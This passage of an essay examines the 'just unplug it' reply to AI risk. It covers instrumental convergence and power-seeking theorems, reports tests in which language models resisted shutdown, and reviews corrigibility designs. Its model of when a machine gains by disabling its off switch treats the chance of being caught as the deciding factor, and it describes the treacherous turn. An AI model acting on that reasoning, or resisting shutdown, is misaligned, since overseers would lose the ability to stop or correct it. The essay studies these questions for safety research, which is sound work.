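These claims described the machines of 2018 fairly but were weaker as forecasts. Puri's comparison of power consumption shows that AI was expensive to run, but a company with enough money can pay for the electricity. Giannandrea also said of general AI that "we just have no idea what the timeline is", and Greiner called its arrival unpredictable. If so, nobody could know that it was far off. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, made this point on the same stage, saying that it could happen faster or slower than people think and that the uncertainty bears on how they should prepare. The physicist Max Tegmark asked whether Giannandrea would ignore climate change because it was a few decades off. Giannandrea answered that Google did support researchers elsewhere who studied the long-term question.

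The argument that the danger is remote also gets weaker as machines improve. At the American Museum of Natural History's 2026 debate, Chris Callison-Burch, who teaches AI at the University of Pennsylvania, described systems such as Claude Code as competent research assistants. A program that can do research is much more general than one that plays only Go, so Giannandrea's example had lost most of its force in eight years. The argument that people can always cut the power does not go out of date in the same way.

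Switching machines off also came up at the American Museum of Natural History in 2018, though nobody used it as an argument about superintelligence. Greiner recalled that people had feared a robot vacuum cleaner until they saw one, and said that if a Roomba "gets uppity, you just give it a whack". An audience member asked whether it would be murder to pull the plug on a sentient machine that was trying to kill you. Tegmark replied that the police are already allowed to kill a human attacker, then moved on to the rights of conscious machines, and nobody on the stage asked whether pulling the plug would work.

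### Three names from 2023

Some people are known for the unplug retort on thin evidence. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an April 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, lists the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the writer Michael Shermer and the economics blogger Noah Smith as sceptics who find it inconceivable that a hostile AI could end the human race. It then discusses their objections under the heading "Just turn the computer off, bro". The heading is the post's own wording, so it isn't evidence that any of the three thought turning the computer off would be enough.

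According to the post, they mainly objected that AI systems are merely computer programs, and that everyday computers are not dangerous. This is a claim about how much harm a program could do, not about whether people could stop it. The complaint against Aaronson is that he demanded a specific scenario in which AI kills everyone. One commenter objected that Aaronson had asked this about GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, then the next models expected from OpenAI, not about a vastly superhuman machine. Asking how a particular model would kill everyone does not amount to claiming that people could simply unplug it.

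*Stuxnet, not Skynet* tries to supply the missing scenario without any exotic technology. A company relies on an AI adviser that secretly copies itself into rival companies' systems. Some firms get scared and shut their advisers down, but they fall behind the firms that don't. Eventually the people meant to watch the machines see false information on their screens, as Iranian technicians did when the computer worm Stuxnet attacked the nuclear site at Natanz. People in this story could often reach a switch, but at first they fail to decide to use it, and later they fail to detect that anything is wrong.

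The story shows how people might not use a working off switch, but not how likely that is. Another commenter objected that the story depends on a single AI controlling robot factories, drones and laboratories. If people kept control of those, or if other AI systems opposed the hostile one, the events in the story would stop well before the end of humanity.

### How Neil deGrasse Tyson came to want a treaty

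Neil deGrasse Tyson, the astrophysicist who directs the Hayden Planetarium in New York, is unusual because he talked about AI in public for more than a decade and his view changed greatly over that time. In April 2015 he was already known as a calm voice on the subject. SelfAwarePatterns' *Should we fear AI?* (2015) discussed a round-up of famous people's opinions, including those of Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, and called Tyson's the only one worth listening to. At about the same time, Tyson heard the opposite case from Musk himself, who explained why he feared superintelligence in *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*, an episode of Tyson's radio show StarTalk.

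At the American Museum of Natural History's 2018 debate, an annual event he hosts, Tyson saw no ground for declaring that a smart enough computer would become conscious. His "deepest skepticism", according to the museum's transcript, was that "we don't really understand consciousness right now in humans". He joked that bookshops have shelves of books on consciousness and only about two on gravity, because people keep writing about what they don't understand.

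Tyson did argue that evening that a general AI would probably make superhuman decisions when it came, because computers were already superhuman at one task after another. But he tied the danger to consciousness, and two of his panellists told him this was a mistake. Wellman said people would face the same problem with a machine that could do any job as well as a person, conscious or not. When a girl in the audience asked about machines with emotions, Tegmark said nobody would like to be chased by a heat-seeking missile, which has no emotions.

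These answers addressed Tyson's argument directly, but he was still dismissive five years later. InformationWeek's *DOS Won't Hunt* describes his keynote at a technology conference in 2023. He accepted that AI needed some checks and balances, but rejected the idea of machine overlords dominating the world. When heads of AI companies say that we should fear it, he said, "we presume they understand what they're talking about".

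By March 2026 Tyson had changed his position. Closing the American Museum of Natural History's debate, he said that most AI would become part of people's lives, as satellite navigation had, but he made an exception for AI that surpasses all human intelligence. "I have to agree with Nate," he said, referring to Nate Soares, who had just called for a treaty against building smarter-than-human machines. Tyson called this branch of AI lethal and said that everyone needed to agree by treaty not to build it. He cited the Cold War, arguing that both sides came to the table and began to limit their weapons once they understood that a nuclear exchange would kill everybody.

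Tyson did not say what had changed his mind. Possible causes include Soares's argument that evening, Soares's book, and Tyson's recent StarTalk interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton told him that he had become really nervous in early 2023, when it struck him that digital intelligence might just be better than the brain's kind (The Singju Post, 2026, transcript dated 28 February). Progress in AI may have influenced Tyson as much as any argument. He recalled at the debate that he had once thought no computer would ever play chess as well as people.

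His case shows that a well-informed sceptic can change his mind, but it reveals little about which arguments change people's minds. The argument that consciousness is irrelevant best fitted his stated doubt, yet it had no visible effect for years. Neither his 2018 argument nor the reported 2023 keynote relied on a switch, so his change of position cannot show whether replies to the unplug retort persuade anybody. There is also selection bias, because people notice a celebrity who changes sides and hear less about those who listen and keep their view.

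The other panellists in 2026 heard Soares on the same night as Tyson. Schmidt still thought that people could contain a superintelligence. Callison-Burch called the killer machine speculative fiction and thought job losses a much more significant problem. Cynthia Rush, a statistician at Columbia University, saw no goal-directed behaviour in present systems and doubted that training on more data would produce it. Soares may have persuaded Tyson, but he did not persuade these three, and the number of people he persuaded does not show whether his arguments are correct.

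The kind of treaty Tyson wants would stop people from building the machine, so nobody would have to reach a switch. Soares thought it could leave self-driving cars and medical AI alone, and that it would be easier than nuclear arms control. Governments would still have to find out who was building such a machine and agree to act. Tyson was fairly confident they would negotiate as the dangers became more real. But countries negotiated limits on nuclear weapons only after two cities had been destroyed. If Bostrom is right about the treacherous turn, a superintelligence might give no comparable warning until it was too late to stop it, though weaker systems may provide one. The attack on Hugging Face came four months after the debate, and Amodei cited it in September when he called for slower development.

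## Why would a machine prevent its own shutdown?

According to the argument from instrumental goals, a capable machine may resist a shutdown because it cannot finish its work once it is off. This is compatible with the obvious reason to expect no resistance, which is that machines do not fear death. People have a strong wish to live because evolution gave them one, and engineers have no need to put such a wish into a computer.

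### The chess robot and the cup of coffee

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented the argument at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) explains that even a chess robot could be harmful. The robot's only goal is to play chess, and it can't play if someone turns it off. Judged by that goal, any action that allows a shutdown is very bad, so the robot will try hard to prevent one. Omohundro meant the argument to apply however engineers built the robot, provided that it chose the actions most likely to achieve its goal.

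Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, used the same robot to answer the unplug retort. Roboticists often tell nervous onlookers "We can always unplug it!", he wrote. But a robot that expects a roboticist to keep trying to unplug it has a reason to kill the roboticist, since nothing in its goal counts against murder. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" and said that a system will act on them "unless something explicitly contradicts them". A chess robot that also had the goal of not hurting people might therefore behave quite differently, and Omohundro recommended building machines with cooperative goals. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled that his nine-year-old nephew had followed the logic easily, while adults at some of his lectures had stood up, red in the face, and shouted at him.

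Bostrom made the argument more general. His instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. These aims include staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources. He limited the first to agents whose goals extend some way into the future, and noted that software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy. Such a machine might let people switch off one copy because another would carry on with the work.

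*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Russell's short version of the argument, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A robot sent to fetch coffee has to stay on until the coffee arrives, even if it has no interest in its own survival.

### When disabling the switch pays

So far the argument shows only that a machine has a reason to resist shutdown. Whether it acts on that reason depends on how much it would lose by resisting and how likely resistance is to work. Suppose finishing a task is worth 100 points to a machine, and there is a 10% chance that people will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.9 × 100 = 90 points. If it disables the switch and loses 2 points in doing so, it can expect 100 − 2 = 98.

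Now suppose that people catch the attempt with probability *q*, and that getting caught ends the task. Disabling the switch is then worth 100 × (1 − *q*) − 2, which is more than 90 only if *q* is below 0.08.

| Chance that people catch the attempt | Expected value of leaving the switch alone | Expected value of disabling it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 | 48 |
| 20% | 90 | 78 |
| 8% | 90 | 90 |
| 1% | 90 | 97 |

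More generally, if the task is worth *V*, the chance of a shutdown is *p* and disabling the switch costs *c*, then disabling it pays when

*q* < *p* − *c*/*V*.

If people had only a 1% chance of using the switch, the right-hand side would be negative, and the machine would do best to leave the switch alone even if nobody could catch it. If they had a 50% chance of using it, the machine would gain by disabling the switch at any *q* below 0.48. This is a problem for the unplug retort, because the more likely people are to press the switch, the more such a machine gains by disabling it first.

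The same calculation explains the treacherous turn. A weak machine is clumsy and people watch it closely, so *q* might be 50%, and it leaves the switch alone. As the machine becomes more capable, *q* might fall to 1%, and it disables the switch, even though its goal and its way of choosing have not changed. Until *q* falls below 8%, it behaves exactly like a machine that would never touch the switch.

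The turn can happen without the machine having planned it. In another passage reprinted in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money. Later it becomes clever enough to realise that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve its goal better. Until then it had no plan to hide, so its makers could have inspected it and found nothing.

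The sum also suggests why people might get a warning. The machine acts on its own estimate of *q*, which could be badly wrong if its ability is middling. If it estimates *q* at 5% when the true value is 60%, it will try to disable the switch and people will probably catch it. So if progress is gradual, as Agar expects, and developers run many machines of rising ability, some attempts are likely to fail before one succeeds. If one machine improves very quickly, there may be no such failures to learn from.

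### Pinker's objection

Pinker argued in his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that fears of an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something", he wrote. In people, reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals because natural selection is a competition, but no such competition shaped computers. He thought people who expect a clever machine to seize power are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

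This argument works against many films, and against anyone who argues that machines will subdue us because we subdued the animals, but it doesn't answer Omohundro, whose chess robot has no wish to dominate anybody. Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and keeping people away from the off switch is a means to almost any goal that takes time. Russell gave Pinker much the same answer.

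Pinker had a better argument against stories in which a machine follows an instruction with absurd literalness. He called these stories self-refuting. They require people brilliant enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge of everything without testing it. They also require an AI that can rewire brains but cannot understand what its makers meant. He argued that working out what a speaker intends and balancing conflicting goals are part of intelligence, so engineers could not forget to include them.

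Pinker's own distinction between intelligence and motivation counts against the second half of this. A machine could be intelligent enough to understand perfectly what its makers meant, yet not care about it and pursue a different goal. Testing doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a machine on the verge of a treacherous turn would pass the tests.

Systems that learn from human writing do seem to pick up some concern for what people want, along with an understanding of it, though. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, tried one of Russell's stories on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. In the story, a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everybody tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked the model to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with this one aim, and asked whether it would infect all living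 humans. It said no, and explained that its goal would be to save lives without creating needless harm. A reply in a conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do if it had the power, but this one does count against the picture of AI as a genie that takes every wish literally.

Pinker's remaining arguments are about whether a machine could succeed. He wrote that without people's cooperation a superintelligence would be "an impotent brain in a vat", because it would need them to build its processors and give it control of the physical world. In the sum above, he was arguing that *q* is close to 1. That is reasonable for a machine in a locked room, but less so once companies connect AI systems to computers and networks so that the systems can do useful work. He also advised against building a malevolent and tamperproof doomsday computer.

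Pinker also relied on the "culture of safety" in advanced societies, where deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks. Russell answered that the same culture produced Chernobyl and Fukushima, and that a working culture of safety consists of people pointing out what could fail. Pinker's figures show that engineers learn very well from accidents by studying accident statistics. That method works only if people survive the early accidents and the machine behaves the same whether or not somebody is watching.

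### The exchange of 2019

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 26 September 2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made a similar case from biology. They argued that natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI did not evolve that way, so its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Even among animals, intelligence and dominance do not always go together. Female Asian elephants and orangutans are both clever, but the elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies and orangutans mostly live alone.

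LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, joined a long discussion of it. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reprints the comments. Russell offered as a counterexample a tiny mathematical world in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. The best plan for fetching coffee then includes pressing the button, with "no hatred, no desire for power, no built-in emotions" involved.

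Zador questioned whether this was the best plan. He argued that killing people is risky for a robot, because others may retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. A robot powerful enough to ignore that risk would have plenty of other options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that he had called the plan best only within the world he had defined, and that he also wanted to avoid a robot nobody could ever switch off.

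Zador was right that Russell's example leaves out the risk. Pressing the button has no downside there and always works, so *c* and *q* are both zero, and any chance of a shutdown makes pressing it worthwhile. But the force field keeps people from using the switch, which is enough to make the unplug retort fail, whether or not the machine hurts anyone.

One of LeCun's replies was that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee, so you can turn it off then. This is correct, and it suggests that short tasks with a clear end are safer than open-ended ones. But it doesn't help anyone who needs to stop the robot halfway, and many valuable jobs, such as running a company's computers, have no end.

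His main reply was that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, which he compared to building cars without brakes. The sum above partly supports him. If the machine's objective also deducted 10 points for disobeying its operators, disabling the switch would be worth at most 88, and the machine would leave it alone. But the penalty has to be large enough for the task. If the task were worth 1,000, disabling the switch could gain the machine 100 points and lose it only 12, so the same safeguard would fail. The comparison with brakes also assumes that the machine, like a car, would have no reason to disable its safeguards, which is the point in dispute.

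Russell answered that companies give powerful systems the wrong objective all the time, and his example was LeCun's own employer, Facebook. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook used to choose content to maximise clicks but had stopped several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that clever people had put a bad objective into a system that reached billions. LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of people noticing a bad effect and correcting it. He thought machines would be easier to correct than people or companies, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly.

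Omohundro's talk had already raised a difficulty with this, which is that a machine has a reason to protect its objective as well as its power supply. The chess robot would resist an engineer who tried to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. If so, the non-interference condition applies to the means of changing the objective as well as to the off switch.

LeCun also proposed a second machine whose only job would be to defeat the dangerous one. He said that with similar computing power it would win every time, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He gave no evidence that they always do. Bengio understood Russell to be worried that such defenders would be armed and could also have the wrong objectives. LeCun answered that they would be more like police than soldiers, with authority only over other AI systems.

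LeCun also argued that goals a machine adopts only as a means influence its behaviour much less than goals built into it. In the calculation above, the advantage of disabling the switch is indeed modest, at most 8 points in 100. A machine that always picks the option with the highest number would still disable it, but one that maximises less strictly might not. Whether a real system would do so therefore depends a good deal on how closely it resembles a perfect maximiser.

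LeCun said that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous. Engineers trained a system in advance to meet an objective, and it then did its task without referring to the objective again, so it could not invent new strategies. This argument was strong in 2019, but it is weaker now that companies sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks on their own.

By the end, the two sides were closer than their tone suggested. LeCun thought they agreed on several points, including that nobody can foresee all the effects of a fixed objective, so people must be able to update it. He thought they disagreed about how likely people were to accidentally build a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective they could not change. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of getting the objective right, while Russell was not. He added that as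 systems become more powerful, mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react, which was also Wiener's worry.

Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student working on these questions, thought the discussion was confused. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, he wrote that he often agreed with Russell and Bengio and that LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points. But he thought the participants should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy in a particular environment, given what people believe about the machine's objective. He doubted that anyone had significantly changed their mind.

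### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to answer that question mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They used Markov decision processes, the kind of simple world in which Russell had placed his coffee robot. Such a world consists of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing the actions that collect the most reward.

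A machine usually has many possible futures if it stays on and only one if it is shut down, so for most reward functions its best future is one in which it stays on. Suppose a machine can end up in any of four lasting states, one off and three running, and each state has a different reward. Four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways, and "off" gets the highest in only 6 of them. In the other 18, a machine that maximizes its long-run reward does best to avoid shutdown. With 999 running states, "off" would get the highest reward in only one case in a thousand.

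Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward in the present state *s*, and *V*\* is the total reward that the best policy collects starting from there. The discount rate *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. E means the average over possible reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. For example, if each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a machine stuck in the "off" state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. If it can move freely between two states and stay in whichever is better, its power is 2/3, and with nine such states it is 9/10.

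The most familiar illustration in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" is the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player. The paper keeps the rules of movement but drops the usual scoring. If a ghost catches the player, the game stops in a single final state, while a living player can reach thousands of others. Optimal play therefore avoids immediate death under most ways of scoring the game, even though most of these look nothing like the real scoring. The paper concludes that if designers tried to deactivate misbehaving agents of this kind, the agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

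The result counters the charge that only people who imagine machines as human would expect them to resist shutdown, because the tendency follows from the structure of the environment and requires no assumption about instincts. However, the result applies to most reward functions, not all, and only to policies that are exactly optimal in a finite world. Turner and colleagues noted that learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expected the main conclusions to carry over. They also pointed out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function rather than an arbitrary one. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner has since argued that trained systems do not actually optimise reward, a caution that applies to his own theorems.

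### What the critics say is missing

Thorstad's strongest objection to the theorems is to the way they count states. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that a machine can enter but never leave, where it does things like count sheep. In the example with three running states, a Dreamland of 100 states would contain the best state for 100 out of every 103 reward functions, so by the same reasoning most machines would go there. Engineers would then have an easy way to make machines harmless. But if a sensible machine would avoid Dreamland because counting sheep is much like being off, then counting states is a poor guide to what machines will do.

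He also argues that we can't infer much from the number of bad alternatives about how a particular agent came to have its values. There are many ways to mistreat an old lady who wants to cross the street and only a few ways to help her, but it isn't luck that a decent person helps. Upbringing made the decent values much more likely than the others, and training might do the same for a machine.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried in 2023 to account for training in the mathematics. They assumed that a machine is equally likely to learn any reward function that gives perfect results in training, and showed that it will probably avoid shutdown in some kinds of new situation. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption. He argues that somebody who has learned not to steal garden snakes will not steal an albino snake just because albino snakes never came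 up. This seems right about systems that learn general concepts, but some systems have done well in training and still learned the wrong goal. Thorstad describes a program that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. He thinks such failures occur mainly in very simple systems.

The instrumental argument has a gap even without the theorems. Staying on would help with one of a machine's goals, but that doesn't mean the machine will resist shutdown all things considered. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A shutdown request may also change which action is best, since it is a sign that something has gone wrong. Some designs for machines that accept correction make use of this.

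These criticisms succeed against anyone who claims to have proved that advanced AI will resist people, but they give less support to the unplug retort. Thorstad wants to show that arguments for an AI catastrophe need more evidence, which only requires showing that a machine might accept shutdown. People who say the off switch makes the control problem easy need a reason to expect that a machine will accept shutdown. Thorstad's reason is that training may give machines decent values. If they use that reason, they are relying on motivation selection, which the switch was supposed to make unnecessary.

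*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a middle position, holding that the instrumental argument contains some truth but predicts behaviour better when agents have a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This fits the calculation above, in which the machine leaves the switch alone until its chance of success is high. The argument is therefore a poor guide to how most present systems will behave, but a better guide to how a superintelligence would.

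### Tests on language models

Researchers have begun to test whether language models let people shut them down. In 2025 Anthropic's Claude 4 drew attention for acting to stop a planned shutdown in an experiment with a fictional company. Thorstad regards a later study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) as the most comprehensive so far. The researchers gave thirteen leading models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would lead to their shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer more problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

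Explicit instructions made a large difference. Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the instruction added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

These models may have resisted shutdown because they were unsure which instruction to follow, rather than because they were trying to preserve themselves. They had a task to finish, and at first nobody had told them that accepting the shutdown mattered more. A team at Google DeepMind tested this explanation on three leading models in 2025. Resistance disappeared when the team explained how to comply. It also disappeared when they told the models that they would be wiped out and replaced by a more capable system. A model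 that was trying to survive should have resisted more on hearing this, so the result is good evidence that ambiguous instructions caused the resistance, at least in those models and that task.

The instrumental argument never assumed a survival instinct, so evidence against one does not refute it. A model that keeps working through its problems because it treats the task as the top priority behaves much like the coffee robot. But these models mostly stopped resisting once someone explained the order of priorities, whereas the coffee robot would have continued. Their behaviour in the tests looks more like a mistake about what people wanted than a conflict with them.

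Thorstad adds that Schlatter and colleagues studied a single task in which continuing did no serious harm, and that after the clearer instructions the problem was mainly in one of the thirteen models. He accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations unless developers intervene, but he doesn't think the tests show that they would do so when it would cause a catastrophe.

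The results still matter for the non-interference condition, because an operator in an emergency may not word the order carefully. Grok 4's result was 72% with one plain instruction to comply and 2% with another. Compliance in a simple test also doesn't establish what a much more capable system would do. A model with a strong reason to resist would still comply if it expected people to catch it, so the most informative tests are those in which it has good grounds to think that resisting would work.

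## Can a machine be designed to accept being switched off?

Davis proposed giving a superintelligent machine an off switch that it could not block. Other researchers have tried to design a machine that could block the switch but would have no reason to. If such a design worked, the non-interference condition would hold no matter how capable the machine became. In Bostrom's terms, this is motivation selection with a narrow aim, because the machine needs only to accept shutdown, not to have good values in general.

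In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues drew this question directly from the unplug retort. They quoted Turing's remark about turning off the power at strategic moments and asked how hard it would be to do that to a misbehaving machine. They wrote that the debate had so far relied largely on informal arguments, and they wanted a decision problem they could solve on paper.

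### The shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) had already presented one such model. The paper introduced the notion of corrigibility. A corrigible machine lets people correct it or switch it off, and it does not deceive or manipulate its makers. It also repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports the fault, and builds other machines only if they are corrigible too.

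To make the problem manageable, they studied the crudest form of correction, a shutdown button. They looked for a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes and that the machine tries to maximise, with five properties:

- The machine shuts down when somebody presses the button.
- It does not try to stop people from pressing the button.
- It does not press the button itself or get people to press it.
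- Any machines it builds also obey the button.
- Otherwise it does its normal work as well as it can.

Soares and colleagues did not expect anyone to install such a button in a real machine, and meant the model as a first step towards understanding correction in general. One reason to start with shutdown, according to Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023), is that a system is unlikely to resist further corrections once it has shut down.

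An obvious design is to score the machine's work as usual and reward the machine for shutting down if somebody presses the button. The reward is hard to set. Suppose again that finishing a task is worth 100 points and that there is a 10% chance people will press the button. The machine can either disable the button or make sure that somebody presses it, and it loses 2 points for doing either.

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Get somebody to press it |
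|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95 | 98 | 48 |
| 100 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| 150 | 105 | 98 | 148 |

If the reward is 50, the machine loses by shutting down, so it disables the button. A penalty for being off would make it resist even more. If the reward is 150, the machine gains by shutting down, so it gets somebody to press the button. People press a shutdown button when a machine misbehaves, so a machine that cannot reach the button might do damage on purpose.

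With these numbers, the machine leaves the button alone only if the reward is between 80 and about 102. If interfering had no downside for the machine, only a reward of exactly 100 would work. The right reward may also change over time, because the value of the machine's work changes. Soares and colleagues give the example of a machine that wins the lottery and can then achieve much more by staying on, so the old reward no longer makes up for a shutdown.

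### Making the machine indifferent

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford and one of the authors of "Corrigibility", suggested a reward that adjusts itself. The technique is called utility indifference, because it makes the two outcomes equally valuable to the machine. Let *U*<sub>N</sub> be the score for normal work and *U*<sub>S</sub> the score for shutting down properly. If somebody presses the button after the machine has taken action *a*, the machine gets *U*<sub>S</sub> plus a compensation

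*f*(*a*) = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | not pressed, *a*] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | pressed, *a*].

The first term adds the score the machine would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and the second subtracts the score it expects from shutting down. Its expected total is therefore the same whether or not somebody presses the button. If the lottery raises the value of its work from 100 to 500, the first term rises too. Soares and colleagues proved that such a machine shuts down when somebody presses the button, and that it will not give up any of its normal score to make a press more or less likely.

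They also found two serious faults. One is that the machine has no incentive to make the other machines it builds obey the shutdown button. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machinery obey the button would take slightly longer. The machine would not accept even that small delay, because the compensation cancels whatever it would lose by shutting down badly. People could then switch off the original machine, and the cranes would keep moving.

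The other fault appears when the machine can make the button depend on luck. Suppose it earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Its expected score is 5 if it doesn't interfere. But it could build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so its expected score with the button unpressed is 10. The compensation for shutdown matches that score and gives the machine 10 after tails as well, so it builds the arm. Soares and colleagues warned that such a machine might take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

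They were equally sceptical of adding penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button. A machine that still stands to gain by deception has a reason to look for deceptions the penalty does not cover. They compared such penalties to a cooling element added to a toaster to stop its heating coil from burning the bread. They wanted a design that gave the machine no reason to search for such tricks, and concluded that nobody yet had one.

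Even "off" is hard to define for a machine that has started to act in the world. If it is halfway through putting up a building, stopping every crane at once could endanger people nearby, while taking the building down safely might require parts of the machine to keep running for days. Unplugging the machine poses the same danger, since a power cut also stops the cranes.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson turn one of these failures into a proposal to build machines whose goal is to shut down. If such a machine escaped its makers' control, it would push its own off-button instead of harming anyone, so the design includes a tripwire. They consider the worry that the machine would manipulate people into switching it off, but think it is not so serious. Their argument is good for a machine that can reach the button. But people would have to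 keep the button out of reach to get any work done, and that would give the machine a reason to make trouble.

### Google's "big red button"

A machine may also learn to avoid its off switch by trial and error, without working out that it needs to stay on. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that learns from rewards. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of fetching a box from outside. But it rains half the time, and then somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore brings 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended. By the same process, a robot that could disable its switch might learn to do so.

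Orseau, who worked at Google DeepMind, and Armstrong wanted robots to learn as if they would never be interrupted again. They treated an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's choices, not as part of the task. Whether this is enough depends on how the robot learns. Q-learning, a standard method, rates an action by the best that could follow it, so an override does not lower the rating in the long run. Sarsa, another method, rates an action by what the robot actually did next, even under an override, so the robot learns to avoid interruptions. A small change to Sarsa fixes this.

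The Machine Intelligence Research Institute publicised the work on 1 June in *New paper* (2016). News reports that month described the work as Google building a "big red button" to stop dangerous AI. The phrase appears in the paper's abstract, which mentions an operator who may need "to press the big red button". But Orseau and Armstrong assumed a working button rather than building one, and asked how to stop a robot from learning the wrong lesson when people used it. The Future of Humanity Institute (2016), where Armstrong worked, described the research more accurately as a way to interrupt learning agents safely and repeatedly.

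The news reports could mislead readers into thinking that Google's AI systems had lacked an off switch and that the new button would stop a superintelligence. The second mistake is easier to excuse, because the paper did mention superintelligence. As a counterexample to Omohundro's and Bostrom's worry, it described an idealised agent that learns to behave optimally in a very wide class of environments and still does not learn to resist interruption. The agent is too demanding for any real computer to run, but it shows that great ability to learn does not by itself lead to resistance. However, the result holds only in the long run, and the proof defines the override as part of the agent, so it does not cover a machine that finds a way to remove the override.

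Orseau and Armstrong also assumed that the designers had given the robot a correct reward. In *Interruptibility* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and co-wrote "Corrigibility", therefore treats their problem as one part of corrigibility: after an interruption, an agent "must not learn to avoid future interruptions".

### The Off-Switch Game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to give the robot a positive reason to keep its off switch. Their robot's goal is to do whatever the human wants, but it is not sure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the human is *u*. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or press the switch.

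If the robot acts at once, the expected value is E[*u*], the average over everything *u* might be. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. A human who knows *u* will allow the action when *u* is positive and stop it when *u* is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(*u*, 0)]. The central result is that

E[max(*u*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*u*], 0).

This is true because max(*u*, 0) is always at least as large as both *u* and 0. So deferring to a perfectly informed human is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might be good or might be bad.

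Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off yields 0. If the robot defers, the human allows the action in the good case and stops it in the bad one, which yields an average of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot has a reason to keep its off switch because the human's decision depends on whether the action is good. It has no such reason to accept a lightning strike that cuts its power, because lightning is no more likely to strike when the action is bad.

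Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*.

This is better than switching off as long as *e* is below 3/7, or about 43%, which leaves plenty of room for error. But that threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good.

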